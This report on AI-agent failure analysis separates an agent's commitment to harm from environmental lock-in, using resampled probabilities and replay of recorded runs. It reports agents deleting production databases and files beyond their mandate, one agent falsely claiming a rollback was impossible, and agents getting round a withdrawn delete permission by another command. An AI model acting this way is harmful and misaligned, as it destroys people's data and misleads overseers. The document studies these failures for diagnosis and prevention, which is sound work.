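# Separating an AI agent's commitment to harm from an environment that no longer permits a safe outcome

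## How a harmful outcome becomes unavoidable during an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a database. The model issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, repeating this until it reports the task done or hits a limit. Companies now let such agents work on live servers and databases, and some runs have destroyed data that people depended on. An engineer reviewing such a run will want to know when the loss became unavoidable. This may have happened because the agent settled on a destructive course while the data was still safe, or because the data could no longer be saved, whatever the agent did next. Both can happen in the same run, at different steps.

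An invented case, run A, has both. An operator tells an agent to free disk space on a database server.

1. The agent looks through the storage volumes and notes that one of them is a stale copy. The note is wrong: the volume holds the live database.
2. The agent deletes the volume's snapshots, the saved earlier states from which an operator could have restored it.
3. The agent deletes the volume.

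No other copy exists. Harm, in run A, means permanent loss of the data.

Real runs have come close to making a harmful outcome unavoidable. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) told agents built on small open-weight models that a test database's disk was 95% full and that they should reduce usage at once. In 72 trials of this task, a backup copy of the orders table lost protected rows because dropping the copy was the easiest way to reclaim space.

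The engineer Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, described a worse case from February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. His agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure based on a file that records what it manages. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicate resources. It unpacked an old archive, which replaced the current file with one describing the live system, and then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the live database and its automated snapshots.

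### What the agent has before it and what the world contains

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It consists of the model with its prompt, tools and sampling settings. The policy is partly random, so the same agent may act differently each time it continues from the same point. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations in one run, and a prefix is that sequence up to a chosen step. For example, one prefix of Run A ends at the wrong note, another at the deletion of the snapshots, and a third at the deletion of the volume.

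Each prefix leaves behind a context and a world state. The context is the text the agent has before it, including its own earlier reasoning and notes. The world state is everything outside that text that later events depend on, such as files, databases, sent messages and running jobs. Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that the conversation is only one part of an agent's execution, because the agent's actions change things that persist.

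Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, make a similar distinction and add that an operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can roll back the world only as far as the agent's actions allow. Their definition of world state covers only changes that the agent caused. This report also includes events such as a colleague's deletion, a failing disk or a scheduled clean-up job, since any of these can determine whether data survives.

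After step 1 of run A, the context contains one false sentence, but the environment has not changed. The database is still running and the snapshots still exist. The agent will probably destroy the data anyway, because the false sentence makes deletion look like the obvious way to do the job.

How probable that is depends on the agent, but there is some evidence that false beliefs of this kind persist. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before its effects showed. Agents acted on the contradiction in only 7 of the 68. In 41 the agent never mentioned it, and in 19 the agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. Agents that did replan typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. These figures overstate how often false beliefs persist, because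 the sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered. They still give reason to expect that an agent will keep relying on a wrong note after the first sign that it is wrong.

By the end of step 3, the agent can no longer save the data, even if it rereads the note, sees the mistake and does everything right from then on.

That depends on step 2 as much as on step 3. Zhai and colleagues class an action as irreversible when no later action can compensate for it at an acceptable cost, and one of their examples is deleting unique data without a backup. If the snapshots had survived, an afternoon's work would have reversed the same delete command at step 3. So whether an action is irreversible depends on more than the command. Kaya and colleagues give an example from ordinary database software. They opened a transaction, dropped the orders table and rolled the transaction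 back. The table returned on PostgreSQL and SQLite, but not on MySQL and MariaDB, which make earlier changes final before carrying out a drop.

### Which later courses of action count

Whether "no choice" could recover the data depends on which choices are considered. The permitted continuations are the later courses of action that an investigator counts as available, given stated limits on tools, permissions, time, knowledge and outside help. For run A, suppose that the agent can list, read and delete volumes and can message the operator, and that the storage provider keeps no copies. After step 1 there are many safe continuations, the simplest of which is to stop, but after step 3 there are none.

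In real incidents, whether harm was unavoidable can depend on which actions the analysis permits. Grigorev could see no snapshot in his own console, and neither he nor the agent could have restored the database from that account. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot on their side and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The data was therefore lost at the moment of the destroy command unless the analysis permits the provider's help, in which case it was recoverable throughout.

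Whether a safe outcome is still possible can also depend on time and on what the agent knows. ClickHouse, another of the databases that Kaya and colleagues tested, lets a user restore a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, so a continuation that uses the right command within that time saves the table. The investigator has to decide whether that continuation counts as available to an agent that has no way of learning that the command exists, and should state the decision.

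An agent's account of what is possible is unreliable. Kaya and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company founder's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback then restored the data.

### Commitment and lock-in

Policy commitment means that the agent would cause the harm in nearly every continuation from the current context, even though a safe outcome is still possible. Environmental lock-in means that the harm will occur no matter what the agent does next. In Run A, the agent is committed after step 1, and the environment is locked in after step 3.

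Two probabilities make this exact. For a prefix ending at step t:

H(t) = the probability of harm if this agent continues from the prefix

L(t) = the smallest probability of harm that any permitted continuation could secure from the prefix

The resampled harm probability, H, is estimated by restoring the run at step t and letting the same agent continue many times. L is the lowest harm probability achievable by any permitted continuation from that step. L can never exceed H because whatever the agent would do is one of the permitted continuations. An agent is committed to harm when H is close to 1 and L is well below it. Lock-in occurs when L is close to 1, in which case H must be close to 1 as well.

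In run A, H is high after step 1 and L is close to 0. L is still close to 0 after step 2, because the live volume is intact and an agent that stopped there would have lost only the means of restoring it. Step 3 raises L to 1.

Planning theory already makes this distinction. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) calls a state a dead end for a policy if that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from it, and simply a dead end if no policy has any chance. If harm means failing to reach the goal, the first definition corresponds to H = 1 and the second to L = 1. The second implies the first, but a state that is a dead end for one policy may still allow another to reach the goal.

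A "point of no return" therefore has to be defined relative to either a particular agent or all permitted continuations. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for the step after which a particular agent, with a given number of steps left, has almost no chance of success. The agent in run A may reach that point at step 1, although some permitted continuation still avoids the harm until step 3.

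*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "commitment" in a related sense, to describe agents that settle on one interpretation early and follow it for the rest of the run. That description fits step 1 well, but the paper measures commitment by how similar the model's internal states are across repeated runs of the same input, and it warns that an agent can be just as consistent when it is wrong as when it is right. The definition used here concerns what the agent would bring about.

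An agent may or may not be committed to harm, and its environment may or may not be locked in, which gives four combinations. The definition of commitment assumes that a safe outcome is still possible, but none is under lock-in. When the environment is locked in, "committed" therefore describes what the agent would do from the same context if the volume still existed.

| Agent | World | Case |
|---|---|---|
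| Not committed | Not locked in | The agent finds the volume and checks when the database last wrote to it before deciding anything. |
| Committed | Not locked in | The agent has written the wrong note; volume and snapshots are intact. |
| Committed | Locked in | The volume and snapshots are gone, the note still stands, and the agent would delete them again. |
| Not committed | Locked in | The volume and snapshots are gone; the agent has since read the database's error log and would now leave the volume alone, too late. |

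H and L are both 1 in the two locked-in cases, so these two numbers cannot say whether the agent would now choose well.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that seems to have made the right choice too late. A developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While clearing out an old test environment, the agent followed folders that were pointers to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. It then stopped and told him what it had done. By then, the stored history he could have used to rebuild the files was also gone. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Commenters there suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, and if either would have worked, the loss was not yet permanent.

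### Harmful actions and harmful outcomes

A harmful action destroys or damages something, while a harmful outcome is the loss that remains after people have tried whatever recovery is open to them. One often occurs without the other. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, deleted a professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while updating page numbers. He recovered the files from Dropbox.

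In controlled trials, Kaya and colleagues compared how often agents destroyed data with how often the loss was permanent. On Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, and the snapshots restored the rows in all 62. Agents destroyed protected rows at nearly the same rate on MySQL, in 66 of 432 trials, but that set-up had no usable backup, so the rows could not be recovered.

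Whether a trial ended in harm also depends on how the investigator defines harm. Across all nine databases, 392 trials with default settings ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of these only the backup copy of the orders table was lost. Kaya and colleagues reasonably count this as damage, since an operator relies on the backup. Under the definition in run A, losing only the backup matches the situation after step 2, when no harm has yet occurred.

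Lock-in can also have different causes. In run A, the agent caused it by deleting the snapshots and then the volume. If the snapshots had instead expired under a routine retention rule and the disk had failed while the agent was still listing volumes, L would still be 1, even though the agent had done nothing to cause it.

Mixed cases are common. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns a Swedish production whose finished season vanished from a server. Press sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and disputed that an agent was responsible. The edit could not be recovered because the backup system had failed, and nobody has reported that an agent caused that failure. On ClickHouse, a deletion can become final without any further action, once the 480-second window for reversing it ends.

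### What each finding is good for

If the agent was committed while the data was still safe, the repair lies with the agent: a different model, an instruction to check before deleting, some way of catching the false note. If the world was locked in, attention turns to backups, permissions and timing. (Who is responsible is a further matter, and neither finding settles it.)

Both kinds of repair could help. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues with default settings, permanent loss occurred in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials depending on the model, and in 0% to 15.5% depending on the database. The models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the team develops a database tool, so the rates are weak evidence about the best commercial agents. The finding that the model and the database mattered about equally is harder to dismiss.

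Changing the environment can prevent some losses without changing how an agent behaves. When Kaya and colleagues withdrew the agents' permission to drop or empty tables, some agents in the disk-space task were refused and then deleted rows from the same table with another command. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The restriction had blocked one way of deleting the data but had not changed what the agents were trying to do. Backups instead make deleted data recoverable. In a separate test with scripted mistakes and no model, the vendors' minimum backup set-up cut the number of mistakes causing permanent loss on PostgreSQL from 17 of 21 to none. Kaya and colleagues took that backup just before each mistake, which is more favourable than most real schedules, and it would not have made an agent more careful.

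The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 shows that the harm an agent causes can depend on how long its action can be undone. A coding agent found an access token with far broader permissions than its task needed and deleted the storage volume holding the company's production database. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, because one call could wipe a volume without confirmation and the backups were on that same volume. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a person deleting a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a program making the same request through the company's API had none. Railway has since given programs the same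 48 hours, so if an agent made the same mistake today, someone would have two days to notice and reverse it.

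## Resampling a recorded run to find where harm became likely

Because an agent's policy is partly random, the record of a single run does not show how likely its outcome was, either at the start or at any later step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, encountered this problem while collecting failures for a benchmark set in the back office of a simulated online shop. They began with 78 failed runs on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. Five times for each run, they restored it to the point just before its first irreversible action, then let the agent repeat that action and continue by itself. In 16 of the 78 runs, the agent succeeded in at least two of the five continuations.

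Prefix resampling applies the same idea along the whole run. From each chosen step, it samples continuations and estimates H as the share that end in harm. Comparing these estimates across steps shows where harm became likely.

### The procedure

Shen and colleagues developed a way to restore the world state for coding agents whose entire environment is a container, an isolated file system with its own processes. They start a fresh container and re-execute the recorded commands in order, each with its recorded time limit. As they go, they save copies of the container at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the end. A continuation from step 23 can then start from the copy at step 20 and re-execute only three commands.

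After every command, they compare the output, the changed files, the return code and the state shown by git, the version-control program, with those in the recorded run. Twenty-six rules, fixed in advance, mask values that differ harmlessly, such as timestamps and memory addresses. At the first mismatch they discard the new run, because continuing from a different state would measure a different history from the recorded one.

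The agent then receives the recorded messages up to that step, with nothing added. *AgentRewind* (2026) also returns context and workspace to the same checkpoint, but it then inserts a message with what the agent has learned from earlier rewinds. This is sensible for an agent that is trying to recover, but it would spoil an estimate of H because the original agent had no such message.

Each continuation gets a new random seed and only the steps that remain. With a limit of 100 steps, a continuation from step 30 has 70 left. When it ends, the task's own tests decide whether it succeeded. (Shen and colleagues ran 46 of these evaluations a second time and got the same verdict each time.)

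Running hundreds of continuations at every step would be very expensive, so they sample thinly at first and add more where the curve moves.

| Stage | Where they sample | Continuations at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Every saved copy | 8 |
| Narrowing | Midpoints between neighbouring copies whose success rates differ by at least 0.25 | 8 |
| Confirmation | Both sides of the largest drop found | 32 |
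| Point of no return | From the first saved copy with no successes | 24 |
| Judges' labels | Both sides of a step that an AI judge named as the first mistake | 16, sometimes 32 |

A curve took 331 continuations on average, of which about 55 served only to test the judges.

### Why context and world state must come from the same step

If the context comes from one step and the world from another, the agent faces a situation that never occurred in the run. Suppose an investigator of run A restores the context from after step 1, when the agent has just written its wrong note, but the volume is already gone. The agent tries to delete a volume that does not exist, gets an error and may begin to doubt the note. The data is lost in every continuation, whatever the agent does, so the count is 100% regardless of H after step 1.

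*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a system that restores agents after crashes during training. The system treats a prefix as valid only if the logged context, the sandbox's files and its running processes all come from the same completed action. It freezes the container, copies the changed files, saves the processes' memory, and marks the result as usable only when both the files and the memory have been fully saved. Saving only the project's git history would miss packages the agent installed, files git does not track and programs that are still running.

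Restoring only a sandbox's files or only its running programs can be worse than restoring neither. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how, if only the files are restored, a program that is still running has file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If only the program is restored, it works on files that have changed since. *TenonAgent* (2026) lists strict conditions under which restoring the files alone can be enough: every action must run as a fresh process and finish completely, no later action may depend on a background program or an open connection, and everything that has to last must be in designated folders.

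None of these methods can undo changes outside the sandbox. Zhou and colleagues restrict their guarantee to sandboxes that block outside writes, and they exclude any set-up in which the agent can change a remote service. Run A is such a set-up because the volumes belong to a storage provider. Restoring the agent's machine to its state after step 1 would leave them deleted. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that after a restore, agents issue calls that differ slightly from the originals, so safeguards that look for exact duplicates miss them. An investigator who resampled a purchasing agent against a live shop could buy the goods again.

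The investigator of run A would therefore need a replica of the provider, with a copy of the volume and its snapshots, and the estimate would be only as accurate as the replica. For many real incidents, nobody can build one afterwards. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that resetting the environment is often infeasible on production websites and operating systems.

### How faithful the restored state is

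A restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tool calls fail at random at a chosen rate. They used a fixed script in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They took snapshots at 24 states and compared hashes (short codes computed from the data) to confirm that the restored copies matched exactly. The copies still behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed.

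The snapshots had not included the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position as well, all 24 states matched the original run.

Estimating H requires continuations that face the same probabilities as the original run and are independent of one another. They need not repeat the run exactly, since the purpose is to see what else might have happened. For this purpose, the experiment's more worrying result is that five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, including those where they differed from the original. They had all met the same sequence of tool failures. If 24 continuations share failures in this way, they provide less information than 24 independent trials, and the usual error bars will be too narrow. The copies' agreement would also falsely reassure an investigator who never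 compared them with the original run.

It is unknown how much such differences change what a model-driven agent does. The script in this experiment retried until it succeeded, and its final grade never changed.

In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that restoring a copy of the database files had no effect, because the program kept using a version it held in memory. No error appeared, and only a comparison of the databases' contents revealed the problem. Bang and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents that work through a screen, where the screenshot can match even though a hidden configuration file has changed. They address this by running the same later actions from the restored state and checking whether they lead to the same result.

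More continuations reduce random error but cannot correct a restoration that is always wrong in the same direction. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replayed runs to train coding agents, tested imperfect replay by replacing some recorded outputs with outputs from repeated runs. The trained agents got gradually worse, and averaging two samples instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. But that noise was roughly symmetric. If a replica of run A's storage provider always asks for confirmation before a deletion and the real provider never did, a thousand continuations will give a precise but wrong estimate.

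Exact replay also leaves some runs out. Shen and colleagues could rebuild 70 of the 94 runs they tried with their main agent, and 72% with a second one. The failures came mostly from commands that print random values, such as tokens or lists in arbitrary order. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by using a simulated shop with no randomness, where every output must match byte for byte, but few environments where agents do real damage are deterministic.

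### What the curve measures

Shen and colleagues plot success where this report plots harm. Their prefix value is

V(t) = the probability that this agent succeeds if it continues from step t with the steps it has left

V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at 0 in a failed run. The drop at step t, V(t − 1) − V(t), is the success probability that the agent lost at that step.

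The drops in a failed run add up to the value at the start, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, and the final value is 0. In an invented four-step run, V goes from 0.60 to 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 and 0. The drops are 0, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to 0.60, and step 3 accounts for three quarters of the loss. A step that improves the agent's prospects has a negative drop.

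Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. If that drop is at least half of the total loss, they class the failure as a cliff, and otherwise as erosion. By this rule, the failure in the invented run is a cliff. They compute these quantities on a smoothed curve that can only fall, since random error would otherwise add many small false drops.

That smoothing hides some real recoveries. In one run, only 2 of 8 continuations from step 60 succeeded, but all 8 from step 70 did.

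### What Shen and colleagues found

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software in which tests check each proposed fix. The main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues studied failures only on the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times, because on the others the curve changes little or only late. After replay, this left 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations. They repeated the study with a weaker agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, and got another 60 failed runs.

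Of the main agent's 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The weaker agent had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. So in most failures, no single step caused the agent to fail the task.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, while the agent was still exploring. In one run on the plotting library matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from step 5 and none of 32 from step 6. At step 6, the agent only searched for a file, but the search was the first sign that it had decided the bug was in a different part of the code.

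AI judges and a human annotator who read the transcripts mostly picked steps other than the decisive one. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each failed run, and only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the decisive step. The annotator, who had a software background, named a step in 23 of 30 runs, and 2 of those steps were where the curve dropped most.

This comparison makes the judges look worse than it should, because the method itself often misses the decisive step. Shen and colleagues took each measured curve as the truth, simulated new outcomes from it and ran their own schedule again. The schedule recovered the exact step in 28% of these repeats and came within three steps in 47%. It did much better on artificial curves with one sudden drop of at least 0.4, landing within one step 94% of the time, but real drops were usually smaller. Both sides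 of the final decisive interval had received 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs.

A fairer test of the judges is whether success became less likely at the steps they named. Shen and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from before and 16 from after each of 95 such steps, and found no drop in the success rate at 64 of them. With samples this small, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.18, so the test could easily miss a small drop. Still, only 4 of the 95 steps showed a drop of 0.2 or more. A judge's choice of first mistake is therefore poor evidence of where the agent's chances fell, and so is the exact step that resampling picks out. There is better support for the broader claim that most of the damage came early.

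Shen and colleagues also used the curves to find, in 30 of the runs, a point at which starting afresh looked better than continuing. They then made 240 fresh attempts, each limited to the number of steps the original run had left at that point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

### Certifying a point of no return

A step with no successes in a handful of continuations is weak evidence that the agent cannot succeed. To certify a point of no return, Shen and colleagues ask for a statistical upper limit on V of at most 0.15, at that step and at every later step they measured. They use the Wilson bound. For n continuations with no successes, its one-sided 95% version reduces to

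upper bound = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.645

With no successes in 24 continuations, the bound is 2.71 / 26.71, or about 0.10, so the step passes. One success in 24 would raise the bound above 0.15, and the step would fail.

If the agent's true chance of success were 15%, it would fail 24 times in a row about 2% of the time. At a true chance of 10%, it would do so about 8% of the time, so the Wilson bound is slightly too low here. An exact binomial calculation puts the limit nearer 0.12. The 5% error rate also applies to each point tested, so the overall error rate can exceed 5% when searching several points for the earliest one that passes.

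All 47 runs had a certified point of no return, a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. Certification means only that success has become unlikely. In two runs, this point came at step 0, before the agent had done anything, although the agent had solved both tasks in two of its eight original attempts. One of these runs was on the matplotlib task discussed above. In a different attempt at that task, the agent still had roughly a 28% chance of success after five steps.

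For irreversible harm, an investigator may want a much tighter limit than 0.15. By the same formula, showing that the agent avoids harm less than 1% of the time takes about 268 continuations, all ending in harm. Whatever the limit, the result applies only to this agent with this many steps left.

### The effect of a shrinking step budget

Each continuation starts with fewer steps left than the one before, so V can fall just because the agent is running out of steps. In the main study, 31% of continuations used up their steps, and all of these counted as failures. Most of them came from runs that had themselves hit the 100-step limit, where 62% of continuations ran out of steps, compared with 6% for the other runs.

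Shen and colleagues checked the effect by repeating the screening of ten runs with the full 100 steps available from every point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four, in two cases to the last step. For the weaker agent, it moved later in all ten runs, and 58% of that agent's continuations ran out of steps. Its curves are therefore weak evidence of when a task became hopeless, rather than hopeless within the steps left.

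The result was similar without the runs that hit the limit. In the remaining 29 runs, 85% of the labels came after the largest drop or at a step with no drop, compared with 81% in the full set. A late drop in a long run is still suspect until someone repeats the measurement with a full budget.

### From task failure to harm

Everything that Shen and colleagues measured concerns failure to fix a bug. If an investigator defines harm as failing the task, the translation is simple:

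H(t) = 1 − V(t)

Each drop in V is then an equal rise in H. In the matplotlib run, H rose from about 0.72 after step 5 to an estimated 1 after step 6. The certificate of 24 failures in a row means H is at least about 0.90.

The formula does not hold for most harms that people worry about. In run A the task is to free disk space, and deleting the volume does that. A test that measured only free space would record a success in exactly the continuations that destroy the data. An agent that stopped to ask the operator a question would fail the test even though it harmed nothing.

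The investigator therefore has to score harm separately, by checking at the end of each continuation whether the data still exists anywhere. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) similarly scores agents that carry on after an error, by comparing database snapshots from before the error, after it and at the end of the run. It counts an action as harmful if it changes something that the task did not allow, and separately labels whether a violation remains at the end, to distinguish harmful actions from harmful outcomes. This scoring takes judgement, and the raters agreed on whether there was a harmful action in 169 of 200 cases.

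When harm is scored directly, the same arithmetic applies as for the success curve. In a run that ends in harm, the step-to-step changes in H add up to 1 − H(0), so each change shows how much that step added to the risk. However, a short step budget can now bias the estimate in the opposite direction and make H look too low, because an agent that runs out of steps before it deletes the volume has failed its task but left the data intact.

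Measuring rare harms also takes many more continuations. In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, the rate of permanent loss was as low as 3% for one model. At that rate, eight continuations from the start would show no loss 78% of the time. Shen and colleagues left out tasks that their agent nearly always solved, partly because the curve for a rare failure stays almost flat until late in the run. Destructive accidents are often rare failures, so there is little reason to expect their decisive steps to come as early as in the coding tasks.

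Suppose an investigator resamples run A this way and the data is lost in 24 of 24 continuations. The investigator could get that result by resampling after step 1, while the volume still exists, and would certainly get it after step 3, when the volume is gone.

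## Why the resampled curve cannot tell the agent's choice from the state of the world

To illustrate this ambiguity, suppose that at the start of run A the agent would go on to destroy the data in 10% of continuations. This rises to 90% after it writes the wrong note, 95% after it deletes the snapshots, and 100% after it deletes the volume. L, as before, is 0 until the volume is deleted and 1 from then on. The first two percentages are consistent if the agent writes the wrong note in one run in nine and does no damage in the others, since a ninth of 0.90 is 0.10.

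Run B begins with the same request and the same database. At step 1, the agent launches a storage job to compact the volume. While the job runs, nobody can cancel it or access the volume and its snapshots, and it destroys both with probability 0.90. At step 2, the agent reads in the job's log that the job has passed a stage where it sometimes aborts harmlessly, which raises the probability of destruction to 0.95. At step 3, the agent reads in the log that the data is gone. The agent launches such a job in one run in nine and does nothing else that endangers the data, so H starts at 0.10 here too.

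In run B, L starts at 0 because an agent that never launched the job would lose nothing. After the launch, no permitted continuation is better than waiting, and L rises to 0.90, then 0.95, then 1.

| Point in the run | H, both runs | L, run A | L, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| After step 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| After step 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

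Both runs are invented cases, and so are their numbers. An investigator who resampled either of them would get only the H column. (In run B, even that requires a replica in which the job's fate is open again each time.)

### Splitting each rise in two

Let G be the difference between H and L, so that at every point

H(t) = L(t) + G(t)

G is the harm that the agent could still avoid but would not. It is never negative, because L never exceeds H, and never more than 1 − L, because H never exceeds 1. Since H = L + G, each step's change in H is the change in L plus the change in G.

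| Step | Change in H, both runs | Run A: change in L | Run A: change in G | Run B: change in L | Run B: change in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.05 | +1.00 | −0.95 | +0.05 | 0 |

At step 1 of run A, the agent writes a false sentence and changes nothing in the world, so the whole rise of 0.80 is in G.

Deleting the snapshots in step 2 changes the world, but L stays at 0 because the best continuation leaves the volume alone and never needs a snapshot. H rises because in some continuations from step 1, the agent deleted the volume, noticed its mistake and restored a snapshot, which is no longer possible. The agent's belief is the same as before. G therefore measures avoidable harm, and it can rise even when the agent hasn't changed its mind.

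At step 3, H rises by only 0.05, because L rises by 1.00 while G falls by 0.95. The wrong note is still there, and G falls because a better choice can no longer prevent the harm, not because the agent has improved.

In run B, the launch raises L by 0.90 and reduces G from 0.10 to 0. Before the launch, all of the risk came from an action the agent could still have avoided. Afterward, the agent behaves as well as any agent could, but the data is still lost nine times in ten. L and H both rise at steps 2 and 3 because the log gives new information about how the job is going, not because the agent does anything to make the data less safe.

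Over the whole run, L rises by 1.00 and G falls by 0.10 in both cases, because both runs begin with a danger the agent could avoid and end with the data gone. But L rises at the last step in run A and almost entirely at the first step in run B.

### Reading a curve when L is unknown

Two runs can have the same resampled curve for opposite reasons. At each point, the resampling result is consistent with any value of L from 0 to H, and sampling more continuations only narrows the estimate of H. The rule Shen and colleagues use for task failures would classify both runs as cliffs with step 1 as the decisive step, because step 1 accounts for 0.80 of the total rise of 0.90. But after step 1, correcting the note could still save the data in run A, while no correction to the agent would help in run B.

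Reading the continuations as well as counting them would help. In run A, the agent keeps deleting a volume that could still be saved, and in run B it keeps waiting for a job. That is good evidence, but using it requires judging what else the agent could have done, which the curve doesn't show.

An irreversible act barely moves the curve if the agent was already committed to it. Shen and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, the drop in success at a step is the negative of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's own average behaviour at that point. By step 3 of run A, the agent would delete the volume in 19 continuations out of 20, so actually deleting it is only 0.05 worse than average, although it is 1.00 worse than stopping. In general, if the agent takes a fatal action with probability p and otherwise avoids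 harm, taking that action raises H by 1 − p.

A rise of 0.05 is also hard to detect. With 32 continuations before step 3, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, and there is a 19% chance that all 32 end in harm, which would make the curve look flat across the deletion. The rise is too small to trigger closer sampling at step 3 under the coding study's threshold of 0.25.

Once the environment no longer permits a safe outcome, every continuation ends in harm. The harm rate would still be 100% if the investigator gave the agent a better prompt or replaced the model, so uniform harm at that point is no evidence about the agent.

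The same problem appears before lock-in is complete. When L is 0.95, as it is after step 2 of run B, H can differ by at most 0.05 between a reckless agent and a perfectly careful one. Even with the careful agent, all 24 continuations would lose the data about 29% of the time.

A safe continuation is evidence against lock-in. If the investigator has restored the state faithfully and one continuation ends with the data intact, L was below 1. An upper limit on H is also an upper limit on L, so if 12 of 24 continuations end safely, the one-sided 95% upper limit on both is about 0.66. One or two safe endings are much weaker evidence. In run B after step 1, one continuation in ten ends safely even though no choice by the agent can improve those odds.

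Even if all 24 continuations end in harm, a safe outcome may still have been possible. H is probably high, but L may be anywhere from 0 to H. The investigator has found that this agent does not avoid the harm, but needs a different test to find out whether anything else could.

In a deterministic world, a low H late in a run also limits L at every earlier step, because L can never fall from one step to the next. Any good continuation from a later step was already available earlier, through the steps in between. In the coding run that recovered between steps 60 and 70, if harm means failing the task, the eight successes out of eight at step 70 put the upper limit on H there at about 0.25. L at step 60 was therefore also at most about 0.25, although the estimate of H there was 0.75. The samples are small, but at least half of the probability of failure at step 60 seems to have been avoidable,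 and the agent did avoid failure in that run.

Most of the drops in success in that study were probably changes in G too. In 81% of the main agent's failed runs, the agent only read something at the decisive step. Reading a file does not change the repository, so another agent could still have fixed the bug. However, Shen and colleagues did not measure L, and their step limit could have raised it late in a run, because hardly any agent could write and submit a fix with one step left.

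### Two meanings of "point of no return"

Shen and colleagues certify a point of no return only for a particular agent, but they call the task "lost" at that point. In the matplotlib run from the previous section, the agent reached that point by searching for a file, which damaged nothing.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) defines "goal loss" by what the environment still allows. A state is good if some finite sequence of actions leads from it to the goal, and goal loss occurs at the step that moves the environment from a good state to one that is not good. If the goal in run A is to preserve the data, goal loss occurs at step 3.

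Wang's definition does not depend on the agent's tendencies, step limit or knowledge. The goal counts as reachable even if reaching it takes a sequence of a thousand commands that no agent would think of. Wang also assumes a deterministic environment, so each state is either recoverable or not. The state of Run B after its first step is neither, and describing it requires a probability such as L. Wang notes that the definition gives a structural criterion, which a system may be unable to compute while running.

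Wang also proves an inequality that matches the upper limit H places on L. If a system is scored on whether it is in a goal state after a fixed number of steps, its success rate cannot exceed its probability of avoiding goal loss up to that point. But a low success rate does not imply that goal loss is likely. An agent that keeps trying the same useless command may never lose the goal and never reach it, so its success rate can be zero even though nothing has gone irreversibly wrong.

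Evaluations of computer-use agents and robots also use the term in the sense that concerns the environment. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), annotators mark which subgoals a computer-use agent is working towards at each step. They separately mark whether the agent could still complete the selected subgoal in the current environment if it took appropriate actions. The answer is no if a missing file or broken application prevents this, but not if the agent is merely confused.

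In one robot task in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), two arms work together, and neither can reach an item that falls into the gap between them. Another task penalizes a robot for taping a box shut before filling it, and the designers can make the tape anything from easy to peel to permanent. Varying the tape changes L but not the robot's policy.

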